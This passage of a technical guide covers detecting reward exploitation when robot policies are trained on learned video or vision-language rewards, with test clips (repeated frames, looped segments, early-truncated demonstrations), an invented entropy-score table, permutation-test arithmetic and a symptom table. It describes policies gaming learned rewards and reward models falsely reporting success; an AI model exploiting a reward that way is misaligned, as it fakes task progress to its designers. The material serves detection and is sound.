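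A designer can't rely only on a KL budget or a peak in the success curve to detect exploitation. In the drawer experiments, policies trained on Robometer ended about as far from the initial policy as those trained on the ground truth. On the second layout, success and wrong-object failures both rose at every checkpoint, so the success curve had no peak to serve as a warning.

### Checking an entropy or diversity reward before training

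The procedure below applies this evidence to entropy and diversity rewards. The drawer and stacking experiments didn't include such rewards, so whether the procedure works for them is untested.

Start by running the initial policy, labelling each run by outcome and adding up its learned reward over all steps. An untrained policy may never succeed, so it helps to add runs from an agent trained on only the sparse task reward and an exploration bonus. Suppose the runs have these invented shares and totals:

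| Outcome | Initial share | Total entropy score | Share at β = 50 | Share at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm rests | 20% | 40 | 56% | 98% |
| Wrong drawer opens | 10% | 5 | 14% | 1.5% |
| Success | 5% | 0 | 6% | 0.4% |
| Random movement | 65% | −60 | 24% | 0% |

The mean score is −30.5, so every outcome except random movement becomes more frequent at first. Success rises slightly before resting becomes dominant, which would look much like the policy in *TeViR* that learned to close a door and then lost the behaviour. Repeating the calculation with the sparse task reward added, at the weights planned for training, shows whether that reward is large enough to prevent this.

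The initial runs can't reveal an exploit that the policy hasn't discovered yet, so the next step is to make clips of likely ones.

| Clip | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| One frame repeated | Total reward as high as for a successful run |
| A segment looped, or played forwards and backwards | Reward keeps accumulating |
| Right action on the wrong object | Higher total than the runs it could replace |
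| Frames shuffled | Hardly any drop in reward |
| Demonstration cut off early | Reward for completing the task already appears |

Diffusion Reward rose with repeated frames and hardly fell with shuffled ones. The last row applies to rewards meant to detect success. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on success judgments from a vision-language model. The learned reward rose, but the policy never completed the task, because the model often reported success too early. To find such errors before training, they truncated each demonstration at every frame and scored all the resulting clips. They then rewrote the model's instruction to reduce false successes. Their measure adds the share of failures judged correctly to 0.01 times the share of successes judged correctly. A model that always answers "failure" gets 1.00 out of a possible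 1.01, so a designer should look at both shares separately.

Tests should also vary the camera position and lighting. The resulting change in reward should be small compared with the difference in reward between a success and a failure. If turning on a lamp raises the total reward by 20, and a success earns only 10 more than a failure, the policy may gain more from finding better light than from doing the task.

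Rewards that take an instruction, such as DiTaR and Dream2Reward, also need testing with reworded instructions. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) scored 2,390 robot recordings under 21,673 rewordings of their instructions in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*. When the rewording described the goal instead of the action, or the reverse, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave the same recording both failing and passing scores in 61% of cases, compared with 9% for the smaller version of RoboReward. Among models with similar average error, those with fewer contradictory scores also selected better recordings.

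### Comparing runs and deciding when to stop

The main experiment compares training with and without the learned reward term, with everything else kept the same, including the sparse reward, the exploration bonus and the time between frames. If a simulator provides a detailed ground-truth reward, a third set of runs trained on it shows whether the algorithm can learn the task at all.

The number of runs per reward limits how small a p-value an exact permutation test can give. This test, which Luo and colleagues used, computes the fraction of possible relabellings of the runs that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. With three runs per reward, there are only 20 ways to divide the six runs, so a two-sided test can't give a p-value below 0.1. The minimum falls to 0.03 with four runs per reward and to 0.008 with five, which is the value Luo and colleagues report for their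 first comparison.

Researchers should plot the learned term and the exploration bonus as separate curves at regular checkpoints, alongside the true success rate and the rate of each kind of failure. Training should stop when the learned reward keeps rising while success stalls or falls, or when one kind of failure grows faster than in the runs without the learned term. Small differences may be noise. If the true success rate is 50%, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 7 percentage points with 100 test runs each, and about 3 with 512. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest measured success rate biases that rate upward, so the final policy needs fresh test runs.

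The table lists likely causes of common symptoms. Several causes can produce the same curve, which is why each needs a further check.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward rises, success stays low, robot barely moves | Still scenes are easy to predict | Score still clips with more time between frames, then try rewarding the change in score |
| Learned reward rises, success stays low, robot visits odd states | Confident wrong predictions | Compare predicted frames with the real ones and measure ensemble disagreement |
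| Success and one kind of failure rise together | That failure outscores the runs it replaces | Compare mean scores by outcome and, in simulation, re-render the frames |
| Success rises, then falls while learned reward rises | A failure has the highest scores | Watch the highest-scoring runs and return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Learned reward and success both stay low | Noisy rewards, a coding error or too little exploration | Average more samples, check which frame each reward belongs to, and vary the bonus |
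| Learned reward stays low, success is lower than without it | Penalties for unfamiliar states discourage exploration | Reduce the weight of the learned term and plot each part of the reward |
| Learned reward jumps when the camera or light changes | The model responds to appearance more than behaviour | Inspect the encoder's reconstructions and add varied images to its training data |
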